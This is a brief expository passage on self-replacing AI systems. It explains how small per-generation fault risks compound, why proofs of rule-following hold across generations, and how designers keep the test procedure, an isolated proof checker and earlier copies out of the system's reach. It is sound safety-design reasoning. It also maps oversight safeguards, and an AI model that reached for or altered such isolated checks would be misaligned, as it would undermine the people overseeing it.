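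The best reason to want proofs is that small risks add up when a system replaces itself many times. If each replacement has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious fault, a thousand replacements have only about a 37% chance of introducing none. A valid proof that every later version obeys a rule does not weaken with each generation. But designers can also reduce the risk by keeping some parts out of the system's reach, such as the test procedure, a proof checker on separate hardware, and copies of earlier versions. Because the system never replaces these parts, it does not have to prove that new versions of them are trustworthy.
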